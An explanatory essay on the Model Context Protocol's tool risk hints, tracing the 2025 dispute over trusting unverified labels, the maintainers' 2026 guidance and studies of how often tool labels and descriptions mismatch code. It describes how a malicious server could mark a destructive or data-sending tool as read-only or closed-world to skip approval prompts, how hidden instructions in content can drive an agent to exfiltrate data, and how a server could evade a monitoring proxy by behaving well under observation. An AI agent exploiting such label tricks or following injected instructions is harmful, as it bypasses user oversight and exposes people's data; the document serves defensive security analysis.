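# Careless and malicious tool server authors: how much risk hints can be trusted

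## What a tool hint is and the two ways it can be false

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that another program carries out, such as searching a database, sending an email or deleting a file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) put downloads of their main software kits at close to half a billion a month when they released the current revision on 28 July. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a tool server, and anybody can write one.

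A server's author may attach up to four yes/no labels about risk to each tool. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy things, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and whether it reaches the outside world. MCP formally calls these labels annotations, but each has a name ending in "Hint", which describes them better because the author fills them in and nobody checks them.

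### How an agent comes to call a tool

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and passes messages between the model and the servers. The Model Context Protocol overview uses "client" for the connector inside the host that talks to a server, so a rule for clients is in practice a rule for whoever builds the host.

Suppose a user has installed a file-management server with two tools, `search_files` and `delete_file`, and asks the agent to clear out old drafts. The host requests the server's tool list, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary English, a schema for its arguments and, if the author included them, the hints. The host gives this list to the model, which chooses `search_files` first and supplies its arguments. The host can then send the call straight to the server, or first show the user an approval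 prompt asking whether the call may go ahead. Once the call goes through, the server runs its code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model so it can choose the next step.

The specification's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. But an agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, and confirming every step is tiresome, so people who build hosts look for a reason to skip some prompts. A label such as "this tool only reads" gives them an obvious one.

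The host works from the list entry and never sees the tool's code. It can at least partly check other parts of the entry. For example, if an author publishes a schema for a tool's output, the host can compare each result with the schema and catch a mismatch. It has no comparable check for hints, because a tool that deletes a file and a tool that only reads it can both return "Done".

A tool's hints can also change after installation, because a server's tool list may change over time. In the current revision, each list comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the host may reuse its copy.

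### The four hints, their defaults and the trust rule

The Model Context Protocol schema, the file that defines every message in the protocol, gives each hint a meaning and a default, which a host should assume when the tool's author omits the hint. The last column shows what a host might do with the hint, based on a post that the protocol's maintainers published nearly a year after hints first shipped in March 2025.

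| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
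| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does and a memory store does not | true | Treat the output as possibly hostile if true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` mean something only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything.

By default, a tool with no hints is treated as one that modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. A hint can therefore only make a tool look safer than it would without one, or repeat what the host should already have assumed. The maintainers suggest that server authors set `readOnlyHint` to true on tools that only read, `destructiveHint` to false on tools that only add, and `openWorldHint` to false on tools with a closed domain. With each of these settings, an author is in effect asking the host to be less cautious, and a malicious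 author would write the same setting as an honest one.

This is why the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a trust rule, which came out of a dispute when it adopted the hints. The MCP page on tools says that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The specification gives words like "MUST" formal force only when they appear in capitals. The schema adds, in lower case and so without that force, that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. So a host may show a tool's display title from an untrusted server, where the worst outcome is a silly name on the screen, but it may not skip a prompt because of that server's hints.

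The specification leaves it to the host to decide what makes a server trusted. A server can report its own name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and the schema advises hosts against relying on them for security. Trust has to rest on something other than what the server reports about itself. A company that runs its own servers behind its own login has such grounds for trust, while someone who has just installed a server found on the internet mostly doesn't.

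In practice, according to the maintainers' post, most hosts treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no further distinction. On that reading, the exception for trusted servers covers every server an agent can call, because somebody installed each one. A malicious server that gets through installation therefore counts as trusted from then on.

### Careless authors and malicious authors

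A false hint can come from two quite different people, and the label alone won't show which.

A careless author is an honest developer whose hints are missing, copied from another tool, out of date or mistaken. For example, a tool might only read files when its author labels it, but a later version might also delete temporary files. Hints can be missing even in MCP's own project. Everything, an example server the project publishes for developers to learn from, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. The developer olaservo (2026) added the rest in a change titled *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, so that the server would be a complete reference.

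Careless authors leave optional fields blank more often than they fill them in wrongly, because leaving a field blank is easier. But their errors don't depend on what an attacker would want. A careless author is as likely to mislabel a tool that nobody would bother to abuse as one that can empty a mailbox, and the errors don't change when a host changes its policy, because the author wasn't thinking about the policy.

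A malicious author is someone who controls a server and chooses its hints to help do harm. This can be someone who bought or stole the account rather than the person who wrote the server. Such an author picks hints to fit the host's rule. If hosts run tools marked read-only without asking, the author marks the tool that copies out the user's files as read-only. If hosts also require `openWorldHint` to be false, the author sets that too, which means changing one word. If hosts ignore hints, the author has no reason to lie and may well label everything correctly.

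A survey of existing servers can measure how often careless authors get hints wrong, and that rate should be fairly similar from one host to the next. It can't give a similarly stable rate for malicious authors, because how often they write false hints depends on what they gain by it. If a survey found no malicious false hints when few hosts acted on hints, that would be weak evidence about what happens once many do.

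The self-interested author falls between these two. This author means no harm but wants the tool to run smoothly. Users complain that the tool keeps interrupting them, so the author marks it read-only, and the complaints stop. Like a malicious author, this one responds to rewards, but is probably much more common.

### What each kind of error costs

A hint can be wrong in two ways, either making a dangerous tool look harmless (a false-safe hint) or making a harmless tool look dangerous (a false-alarm hint). A missing hint also makes a harmless tool look dangerous when the host falls back on the cautious default.

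Suppose a host uses the file server again and follows the simplest rule that honours hints, which is to run any tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true and ask the user about everything else. Suppose also that clearing out the drafts takes forty searches and one deletion. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are ordinary enough for a tidying job.

| Label on `search_files` | Label on `delete_file` | Approval prompts | What the user experiences |
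|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | One question, about the deletion |
| False alarm | Correct | 41 | The question that matters, among forty that don't |
| Correct | False-safe | 0 | The file goes without a question |
| False alarm | False-safe | 40 | Forty questions about searches, none about the deletion |

The false alarm interrupts the user forty times. Perhaps worse, a user who has clicked "allow" forty times may not read the forty-first question. Still, that user has a chance to stop the deletion. With the false-safe hint, the user loses whatever was in the file and may not find out for days. Users also notice false alarms, so an honest author tends to hear about them, while a false-safe hint on a tool that people use properly may go unnoticed for years.

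If a host asks the user about every call, all four rows are the same, at 41 prompts each, and the hints have no effect. They can help or harm only when the host acts on them.

Other hints can also be false without any malice. If an author marks a web search tool as closed-world, a host that relies on the label won't check the results for planted instructions, so a web page with instructions hidden in it can reach the model unflagged. If an author marks a payment tool as idempotent when it isn't, a host that retries after a lost connection can pay twice.

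Accurate hints also miss one kind of harm. `readOnlyHint` covers only whether a tool changes things, and a tool that reads private email changes nothing. The maintainers' post gives the example of a tool called `search_emails`, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. It cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction hidden in, say, a calendar invitation and send the user's data to a stranger, even if every tool involved has truthful hints. Better labelling by authors wouldn't fix this, because the four hints can't express this kind of risk.

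### When the hint is missing

A missing hint isn't false, strictly speaking, since nobody has claimed anything. What it does depends on the host.

A host that applies the defaults will prompt the user before running an unlabelled tool. The prompt is appropriate for `delete_file` but unnecessary for `search_files`. A missing hint can therefore only cause an unnecessary prompt, and an author who wants a dangerous tool to run without one has to give it a false hint.

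A missing hint can be dangerous on a host that ignores the defaults. If the host asks for confirmation only when `destructiveHint` is set to true, it will run an unlabelled `delete_file` without asking, just as if the author had lied rather than forgotten. Programmers can easily make this mistake because, in a language such as JavaScript, a simple test on an absent value gives the same result as a test on false. That result is correct for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, which default to false, but wrong for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, which warn of risk and default to true. The maintainers concede that many servers ship without hints and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so the most common careless mistake, leaving out a hint, can cause unnecessary prompts on one host and let a destructive call run without approval on another.

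### Two claims about what hints are worth

People who think hints are worth having and people who think them worthless mostly agree on the facts above. They differ over two claims.

One argument for hints is that they help in the common case, where people are trying to describe their tools accurately. A host that uses these hints can skip needless prompts and keep the ones about deletions. The maintainers hold that hints work best where they stay useful even though some servers get them wrong, and that hard guarantees should come from network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach what it shouldn't. The argument would fail if authors omitted or botched so many hints that honouring them saved few prompts, or if users who saw fewer prompts read the remaining ones no more carefully.

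The other claim is that the rare malicious server will exploit any trust a hint confers. The maintainers accept the premise that a server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A sceptical post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish, goes further and argues that a hint has no signature or outside verification, so it is only as trustworthy as the server that produced it. On this view, a host that acts on hints lets the server it is supposed to guard against set part of its security policy. The claim would be much weaker if attackers did not need a false hint, either because users approve the call anyway or because a correctly labelled tool can still do hidden harm.

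The two claims are compatible. A host that relies on hints could spare a thousand honest users needless prompts and also let in one malicious server. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare malicious servers are, how much harm one can do, and whether the host can identify a server's author before using its hints.

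## The dispute over unverified hints when MCP adopted them

Before the first hint shipped, MCP's developers argued publicly on GitHub about whether hints could do any good. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol there as a "pull request", which other people then review.

On 26 February 2025 the developer bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool* suggested a single flag that a server could set on a tool if its operations needed the user's explicit confirmation. Such a flag can only add prompts, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving it off on a host that already asks the user to confirm every tool call.

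Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, the AI company that started MCP, went further in pull request 185. It added `readOnlyHint`, which let a server claim that a tool was safe as well as warn that it was dangerous. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, traces the labels in the revision of 26 March 2025 to this pull request.

### Spahr-Summers's question and Hosmer's answer

Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, said during the review that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable."

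If a server sets `readOnlyHint` to true on `delete_file`, a host that relies on the hint will let the tool delete the file without prompting the user. A host that ignores the hint will show the same prompt it would have shown without one. The hint is therefore either dangerous or useless unless the host has another reason to trust that server.

Hosmer, who had proposed the annotations, went further. "Clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers", he wrote, and he applied this to every annotation, even a tool's display title, though "especially the ones that describe operational properties." Presumably he expected hosts to trust some servers and meant the annotations for those. That answers Spahr-Summers for trusted servers, but leaves open how a host knows which servers to trust.

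The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the outcome as a compromise. Every label became a hint, clients had to treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client could decide how much weight to give them based on what it knew about the server. This is a little looser than Hosmer's rule, because a host can distrust a hint without ignoring it, and still show it to the user as the author's claim or weigh it against other evidence. The schema's advice never to base decisions on hints from untrusted servers is closer to Hosmer's rule. The compromise didn't settle what a host has to know about a server before believing its hints, so host developers still had to answer Spahr-Summers's question.

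### The maintainers' tests of March 2026

Nearly a year later, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. On 16 March 2026 Ola Hungerford, an MCP maintainer, published a post with Sam Morrow of GitHub and Luca Chang of Amazon Web Services on what hints can and can't do. It offers five questions for judging a new annotation, and the MCP maintainers call these questions tentative.

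The maintainers first ask what a client would do differently because of the annotation. Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, had told an early draft's author that he couldn't see how a client would behave differently. The maintainers also ask whether the annotation helps a client reason about tools in combination, and whether `_meta`, a field every tool already has for private data, could carry the information instead. `_meta` suits an organisation that runs both the host and the server. Off-the-shelf hosts won't read a private key they don't recognise, so a label meant for them has to be part of the standard. Those hosts are also the most likely to connect to servers written by strangers.

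The other two questions bear directly on the 2025 dispute. One is whether an annotation must be trusted to be useful. The maintainers say `title` is useful without trust but `readOnlyHint` is not, since skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the host trusts the hint. The same reasoning applies to the other hints, but whether they need trust depends on which value the author sets.

| Setting | What a host does if it believes it | Cost if it is false | Needs trust? |
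|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | Shows the name | A misleading name | No, say the maintainers |
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Skips the prompt | A change nobody approved | Yes, say the maintainers |
| `destructiveHint: true` | Warns the user | A needless warning | No |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Drops the warning | A deletion that looks like an addition | Yes |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Retries after a failure | The same action twice | Yes |
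| `openWorldHint: true` | Checks the output for planted instructions | Wasted checking | No |
| `openWorldHint: false` | Skips the check | Planted instructions get through | Yes |

Apart from the title, the only settings a host can accept without trusting the author are warnings that repeat the cautious defaults. These warnings have a small benefit, because they let the host distinguish an author who warns that a tool deletes things from one who said nothing, and word its prompt to match. Any setting that would change the host's behaviour much requires trust.

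The verdict on `title` may also be too lenient. If a host shows the title in its approval prompt, a malicious author can give a deletion tool the title "List drafts", and the user will approve what looks like a harmless lookup. Hosmer's stricter rule would have prevented this.

### Hints and contracts

The last of the five questions is whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say a hint informs a decision and a contract enforces one. In their view, anyone proposing an annotation that is valuable only when true is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, a company can give a database server a login without write permission, so that its tools can't change the data even if their labels are false or their author is dishonest.

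A strict reading of this test seems to rule out `readOnlyHint`. The maintainers say that hosts use annotations mostly to decide when to ask for confirmation, and a host that skips a prompt needs the label to be true. They get around this by saying that hints work best when they're still useful "even if some servers get them wrong." On this reading, a host needs only enough of the labels to be true.

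Whether that's good enough depends on why the labels are wrong. Suppose a host skips prompts for a hundred tools marked read-only, and two of the labels are false. If careless authors wrote those two, they could be any two of the hundred, and perhaps one of them writes a log file that nobody minds. A user might happily accept that for thousands fewer prompts. But if malicious authors wrote them, they are likely to be the two most harmful tools in the set, because the authors chose the label to get those tools past the prompt. The phrase "get them wrong" describes mistakes, and the maintainers deal with lying separately, under the trust rule.

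### The argument that hints are worthless

Nobody in the published exchange called hints worthless. Spahr-Summers said nearly the opposite, on condition that somebody could trust them. But a reader can get from his question to that conclusion with three premises:

1. A malicious author can set any hint to any value, and nobody checks it.
2. The host can't tell a malicious author from an honest one.
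3. The only thing a host can do with a hint is skip a prompt it would otherwise have shown.

If all three hold, a host has no reason to read hints unless it acts on them, and acting on them gives servers a way to bypass its prompts.

Everyone accepts that authors can set hints as they like. The argument also assumes that hosts can't tell authors apart, but a company knows who wrote its own servers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers think hints from such servers can drive policy, while hints from a random server off the internet are "informational at best." Most hosts now trust whatever the user has installed, however, so the assumption is close to right in practice, and the maintainers call the distinction "more of a design opportunity than a widely shipped feature."

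A host could also get help from a third party. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* promotes the company's software as a way to build policy on "verified tool metadata". Dumbris, whose post promotes a rival approach, favours a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its servers. The proxy could monitor what a tool does, infer labels the author never supplied, and raise an alarm if a tool's labels suddenly change. In either case, the host trusts the checker instead of the author. Hints are still useful because the checker can test them, and a tool that is labelled read-only but writes data is shown to be mislabelled. However, a proxy can observe only what a tool has done so far, so a server that behaves well under observation would pass.

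The premise that a hint can only skip a prompt is also false. Dumbris lists several other uses, though some are weaker counterexamples than they seem. GitHub's own server lets users restrict it to tools marked read-only, and about 17% of them do, but GitHub labels those tools itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's labels. ChatGPT's developer mode shows each tool as "READ" or "WRITE", with "WRITE" for any tool that lacks the label. A false "READ" could mislead a user much as a skipped prompt would.

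Running calls in parallel is a better counterexample. According to Dumbris, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs calls to read-only tools in parallel, which roughly doubles the rate at which it sends them, and runs other calls one at a time so that their changes don't collide. A careless author could cause a collision by mislabeling a tool, but a malicious author seems to gain very little from doing so, because parallel calls give the server no new power. If the host still asks for approval separately, this use of a hint is defensible even when the author is lying.

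### The argument that hints are useful

The case for hints also rests on premises, and the maintainers defend some of them better than others:

1. Most authors are honest and try to describe their tools accurately.
2. Their labels are therefore mostly right.
3. Hosts have uses for hints that can survive a few wrong ones.
4. Something other than the hint stops the rare malicious server.

The weakest step in the argument is from honest authors to accurate labels, because honest authors can still be careless. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give no figure for how often existing labels are wrong, so it's hard to say whether a host is tolerating a few errors or many. Dumbris also describes a loop that keeps coverage low. Authors don't bother with hints because most hosts ignore them, and hosts don't build features around hints because most servers lack them.

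The maintainers give more support to the claim that hints have uses beyond prompts. Their best example is a policy engine, software that applies an organisation's rules to each call. A rule might block tools that reach the outside world in any session that has already read private data. The maintainers argue that hints needn't be perfectly reliable if the engine compares them with other signals. An engine might reject a tool's read-only hint if the tool's login has permission to delete data. But this works only as well as the other signals do, and an engine that has only the author's hints still faces the problem Spahr-Summers raised.

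The maintainers leave malicious servers to sandboxing and network controls, and they say that MCP's users fall into two camps. Developers who build autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance, rely on sandboxes and barely notice hints, while enterprise adopters want far more labels than exist today. The developers have the least use for hints, and their sandboxes give them the best protection against false ones. Many enterprises can also use hints reasonably safely because they run some of the servers themselves. The argument for hints is weakest for the person who installs a stranger's server on an ordinary laptop, where the approval prompt may be the only protection. This user is also the most likely to be tired of prompts.

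### Which author each argument has in mind

The sceptical argument concerns malicious server authors, while the case for hints concerns careless ones. Both can be right, which is probably why the 2025 exchange ended with a rule about trusting hints rather than a decision for or against them.

The rule handles malice better than carelessness. A host that believes only servers it has good grounds to trust will shut out most malicious authors, except those who take over a trusted server. But a well-intentioned company can still label its tools incorrectly. If a large, reputable firm labelled a tool two years ago and has since rewritten it without updating the label, the rule gives a host no reason to doubt that label.

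Neither argument accounts for self-interested authors, whose errors all reduce the number of prompts. A careless author's errors are scattered, and a malicious author's are placed where they help an attack. Self-interested authors are often legitimate companies, so hosts will trust them. If they are common, hosts that honour hints from trusted servers will accept many that wrongly mark tools as safe. The number will grow as authors gain more from skipping prompts.

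### Later proposals and where they stand

Two of the proposals filed since then bear on whether an unverified label can be useful. One would add an annotation called `trustedHint`. If it means what its name suggests, it raises Spahr-Summers's question again, because a host would already have to trust the server before it could believe its claim that a tool is trusted. In March 2026 the maintainers listed it as a proposal that had not reached draft status.

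The other is the trust and sensitivity proposal by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, GitHub and OpenAI based it on gaps they had found while running MCP in production. Servers would label tools' responses as well as the tools themselves. Dumbris writes that the labels would accumulate over a session, so sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a yes/no warning would stay on once any server had raised it.

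This limits what a false label can achieve. Suppose a mail server marks its results as sensitive, and a malicious note-taking server then labels its own responses harmless. The session stays sensitive because one server can't cancel another's warning, and the host can require approval before any data leaves. But the malicious author can still omit warnings about the note-taking server's own output. The host may also still depend on each author's label to know which tools could send data out. If the note-taking tool is falsely labeled closed-world and the host trusts the label, the tool can send the mail out without a prompt.

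Dumbris also reports a March 2026 discussion about splitting `openWorldHint` in two, since it covers both reading untrusted content and sending data out. The new `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out of the system, and a separate `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle private data. He expected both in a future revision. They would let honest authors describe their tools more precisely, but a malicious author could omit them as easily as any other warning.

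In April 2026 some of the people behind these ideas formed an interest group to consider them together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* names Morrow and Reichel as the group's facilitators. The group's opening agenda includes the trust and sensitivity proposal, which is still a draft, but not `trustedHint`, though the group says the list is not exhaustive. The group can only make recommendations. Its open questions include how annotations should interact with trust, security and human oversight, which is roughly what Spahr-Summers had asked fourteen months earlier.

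No proposal for a new risk hint has succeeded since. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October 2026, contains neither `trustedHint` nor the trust and sensitivity proposal. Their absence doesn't mean that anyone rejected them, because under the *SEP guidelines* a proposal stays a draft outside the formal process until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it. The protocol's roadmap keeps older proposals valid but requires them to have a sponsor before their next formal review. It also warns that proposals outside its priority areas face a longer queue and a higher bar.

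Risk hints for tools aren't among those priorities, and the next release is due on 30 March 2027. The annotations mentioned in the roadmap are a different set, which mark the intended audience and importance of content. Most implementers haven't adopted those either, and the core maintainers say the project should consider deprecating them if they aren't useful.

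## What authors declare and what their code does

The case for hints depends on honest authors labelling their tools accurately, and MCP's maintainers gave no figure for how often authors do this. Researchers published partial answers in 2026. Three studies counted the hints that authors set. Two others compared what authors wrote about their tools in ordinary English with the code. They did not check the hints, so their error rates apply to the four hints only by inference.

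### How many tools have hints

Researchers who survey tool servers often pick popular ones or repair broken ones until they run. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) instead drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry, a public list where authors publish their servers. The draw covered the 7,258 active servers listed in August 2026 that users download from npm, a store of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. Afsar published the random seed so that others could repeat the draw, and started each server once without supplying credentials or fixing anything. Only 195 ran, while 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

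The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, and 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none, so no server was partly labelled. Afsar doesn't rule out partly labelled servers. A sample of this size could easily miss them if they made up less than about 1.5% of the total, and an earlier run had found four. MCP's own example server, Everything, was also partly labelled until May 2026.

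This pattern suggests that authors decide about hints once for a whole server. If they decided tool by tool, some would surely have labelled only the dangerous tools. Perhaps a framework or a coding assistant fills in the labels for every tool, or the author hears about hints and adds them all at once. A host can therefore learn something about the author from a missing hint but almost nothing about the tool, since an unlabelled `delete_file` usually has no label because nothing else on its server has one.

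Results for better-known servers vary. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, 41.5% of the tools lacked hints, which Afsar attributes to the official reference servers on such lists. But Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, retrieved the tool lists of 100 servers with many stars on GitHub and found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools, so about 82% lacked them. They probably retrieved the lists around February, some six months before Afsar's test, so server authors may have added hints since.

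Remote servers, which run on their publisher's machines and which users reach over the internet, look much better at first. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 remote servers listed in the registry on 27 July 2026. The 4,838 servers that returned lists had 98,291 tools, of which 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four.

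However, one publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), each with all four hints. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%, and the share with all four falls to 30.3%.

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no hints |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of servers that users install | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 highly starred servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| All remote servers that returned a tool list | 98,291 | 26.0% |
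| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The 26.0% figure is fair for a host that might be connected to any of these tools. It's a poor guide to what authors do, because one publisher's decision accounts for nearly half the sample. Authors in general probably leave about half of their tools unlabelled, and a host that applies the cautious defaults will prompt for every one of those.

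### Labels that come from a template

Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, so there are 81 possible combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use, but a few dominate. The most common combination, on 39.9% of all tools, is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Excluding the largest publisher's tools, its share falls to 7.3%, which implies that about 35,000 of that publisher's 44,227 tools, or four in five, have this combination.

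Those labels may well be right. They would suit a large collection of tools that look things up on outside websites, but Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool, so they couldn't check. Anybody who publishes more than a thousand servers presumably uses a program to generate them and their labels. Such a program would repeat a correct label thousands of times, but it would probably also repeat a mistake, such as labeling a tool that writes as read-only, on every similar tool.

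Smaller authors seem to put some thought into their hints. Among servers that offer several tools and set any hints, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints, so most of these authors distinguish between their tools, though not much. On the median server that sets hints, one combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

Many of the labels also have no effect, because `destructiveHint` matters only when a tool isn't marked read-only. Authors set it on 52.8% of all tools while also marking them read-only. It matters on only 12.9% of tools. For 3.1%, the author says the tool may destroy something. For the other 9.8%, or roughly 9,600 tools, the author says the tool changes things only by adding to them.

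Those 9,600 tools are a good place to look for careless errors. An author could easily read "destructive" as "deletes things" and set the hint to false on a tool that edits records, which is wrong under MCP's definition because an edit overwrites existing data. Nobody has checked how many of the 9,600 have this error. Trofimov and Novikov's census records what tool authors declared, and they decline to say anything about what those authors intended.

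### Checking descriptions against code

To find out whether a declaration is true, somebody has to read the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 2,214 servers written in Python. They call a tool inconsistent when

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

Here Φ is what the tool is for and Ψ is the set of effects it has on its surroundings. The first condition covers a tool that does something other than what its author describes, and the second covers a tool with an effect that its author doesn't mention. A warning about an effect that never happens doesn't count, so for side effects the measure picks up only mistakes that make a tool look safer than it is.

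Their program, DCIChecker, first finds each tool in the source code and collects its description. It then follows the tool's function calls three levels deep, to include the helper functions that carry out the tool's actions, and lists any sensitive operations such as network requests or changes to files. Finally, it passes the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judges whether they match.

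Language models tend to agree with whatever a question implies. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 hand-labelled tools. When they asked the model whether a tool's description and code were consistent, it missed more than half of the real mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught every mismatch but raised many false alarms.

DCIChecker therefore asks the model both questions separately. If the answers agree, including on the kind of mismatch, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, it shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision, telling it to examine the code for itself and ignore trivial differences. Of the 400 tools, 38% needed this final decision.

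| Question put to the model | Reported mismatches that were real | Real mismatches that it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: are they consistent? | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse: are they inconsistent? | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The 97.46% overstates the share of mismatches that DCIChecker catches, because half of the 400 tools were ones it had already reported as mismatches, whereas it reported only about one in nine in the full collection. Of the 200 tools it had passed as consistent, five were mismatched. If that 2.5% rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and caught about 1,830, or 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on five tools, but the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

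### What the checker found

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools and found 1,907 (9.93%) inconsistent, or 11.20% excluding tools without a usable description. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 775 servers (35.00%).

About three-quarters of the cases (75.2%) concern what the tool is for. In the most common kind, which makes up 35.40% of all cases, the author describes a feature that the code doesn't have. The remaining 24.8% are undeclared side effects, where the tool changes something, sends data out or uses a lot of resources and the description doesn't mention it. These cases involve about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those the program could compare.

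These figures aren't error rates for hints. Shi and colleagues didn't examine the hints, and some of their examples show that a tool's description can be wrong without its hints being wrong.

In one case, the author describes a tool for local weather forecasts, but the code looks up currency exchange rates. The author probably copied a weather tool as a starting point and never changed the text. Although the description is wrong, any hints copied with it would still be correct, since both lookups only read data and reach the outside world. An agent that wants a forecast gets a useless answer, but nothing worse happens.

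Another author describes a tool as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but the code uploads the file to an outside service for conversion. The author may only have meant that the file starts out on the user's disk. Still, someone who thinks of the tool as local would naturally set `openWorldHint` to false. This would be a false-safe hint, and a policy that blocked outside tools once the agent had read private files would allow this one, even if the PDF were a medical record.

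In the third case, a tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its author writes that the user must first approve each order in a confirmation prompt, but the code submits the order immediately. No hint covers this, because authors have no field for declaring that a tool asks the user for approval itself. An author could truthfully mark the tool as neither read-only nor idempotent, and a cautious host would then prompt the user anyway. But a user who has read the description might reasonably turn off the host's prompts for this tool, believing that the tool has its own.

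### A second count of servers

In *Don’t believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation and code of 10,240 servers. They used a language model to summarise what the code does and what the README and similar files describe, then measured how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. For 1,393 servers, about 13%, the documentation covered less than 80% of the functions.

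The 13% and 35% figures measure different things. Li and colleagues flag a server when its documentation leaves out a good part of what it does, and they ignore features that an author promises but hasn't built. Shi and colleagues flag a server for a single inconsistent tool and also count overclaims. Li and colleagues report no check of their method against human judgement. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt that method and tested it on 197 mismatches they had confirmed, it caught 90, although the rebuilt version may perform worse than the original. Li and colleagues still provide independent evidence that mismatches are common.

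One of their cases comes close to a false read-only hint. The documentation for a server called zerops-mcp describes its access to GitHub as read-only, but its code includes a function, `updateUser`, that changes user information. Another server, longport-mcp, connects to a stock-trading service, and its documentation doesn't mention the functions that place and cancel orders. Both gaps are in READMEs, though, and a host doesn't rely on those. If longport-mcp offers `submit_order` as a tool, the name appears in the tool list, and a user who sees it in an approval prompt will probably understand what it does.

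### Carelessness or attack

The researchers who compared descriptions with code could see that they didn't match, but not why. Shi and colleagues avoid accusing individual maintainers and write that many cases arise without any attacker. They suggest outdated documentation and shared templates as causes. They infer this from patterns in the data, some of which support it better than others.

The 183 servers (8.27%) with three or more inconsistent tools account for 60.30% of all cases. The published totals imply that another 165 servers have exactly two and 427 have exactly one. Shi and colleagues plausibly attribute this concentration to habits and code templates shared across a server's tools. But they rank servers by number of cases, not by rate, and a server with fifty tools has many more chances to reach three cases than a server with four. An attacker who wrote a whole server to do harm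 would also produce a cluster.

They also report that, on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66.01% of the cases are of the server's most common kind. This offers only mild support for the template explanation, in which an author repeats one mistake, because the figure for a server with two inconsistent tools is at least 50% even if the two are of different kinds.

The overclaimed features are better evidence. Someone who wants to steal data has little reason to advertise a cloud search that doesn't exist, since users will notice that it fails and may look more closely. An honest author may have written the description before finishing the code. A self-interested author may overclaim to get the tool chosen. Models pick tools by their descriptions, and Shi and colleagues note that overclaiming can distort that choice. Some of the 35.40% may therefore be salesmanship, which is neither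 careless nor malicious.

The breakdown by Li and colleagues is also evidence against malice. In the marketplace's "Official" category, which presumably holds servers published by the companies whose services they connect to, 14 of 41 servers (34%) fell into the two worst grades, compared with 13.6% of all servers. Among servers with at least 1,000 stars, 26 of 105 (25%) did. These are small numbers, but well-known companies and widely watched projects are unlikely to publish malicious servers. They also tend to have large servers, and the more functions a server has, the easier it is to leave some out of the documentation.

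The result is different for the worst grade alone, where documentation covers less than 40% of a server's functions. These servers are mostly obscure, making up 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars and 1.6% of the rest. Abandoned hobby projects could explain this, as could malicious servers that nobody has noticed yet.

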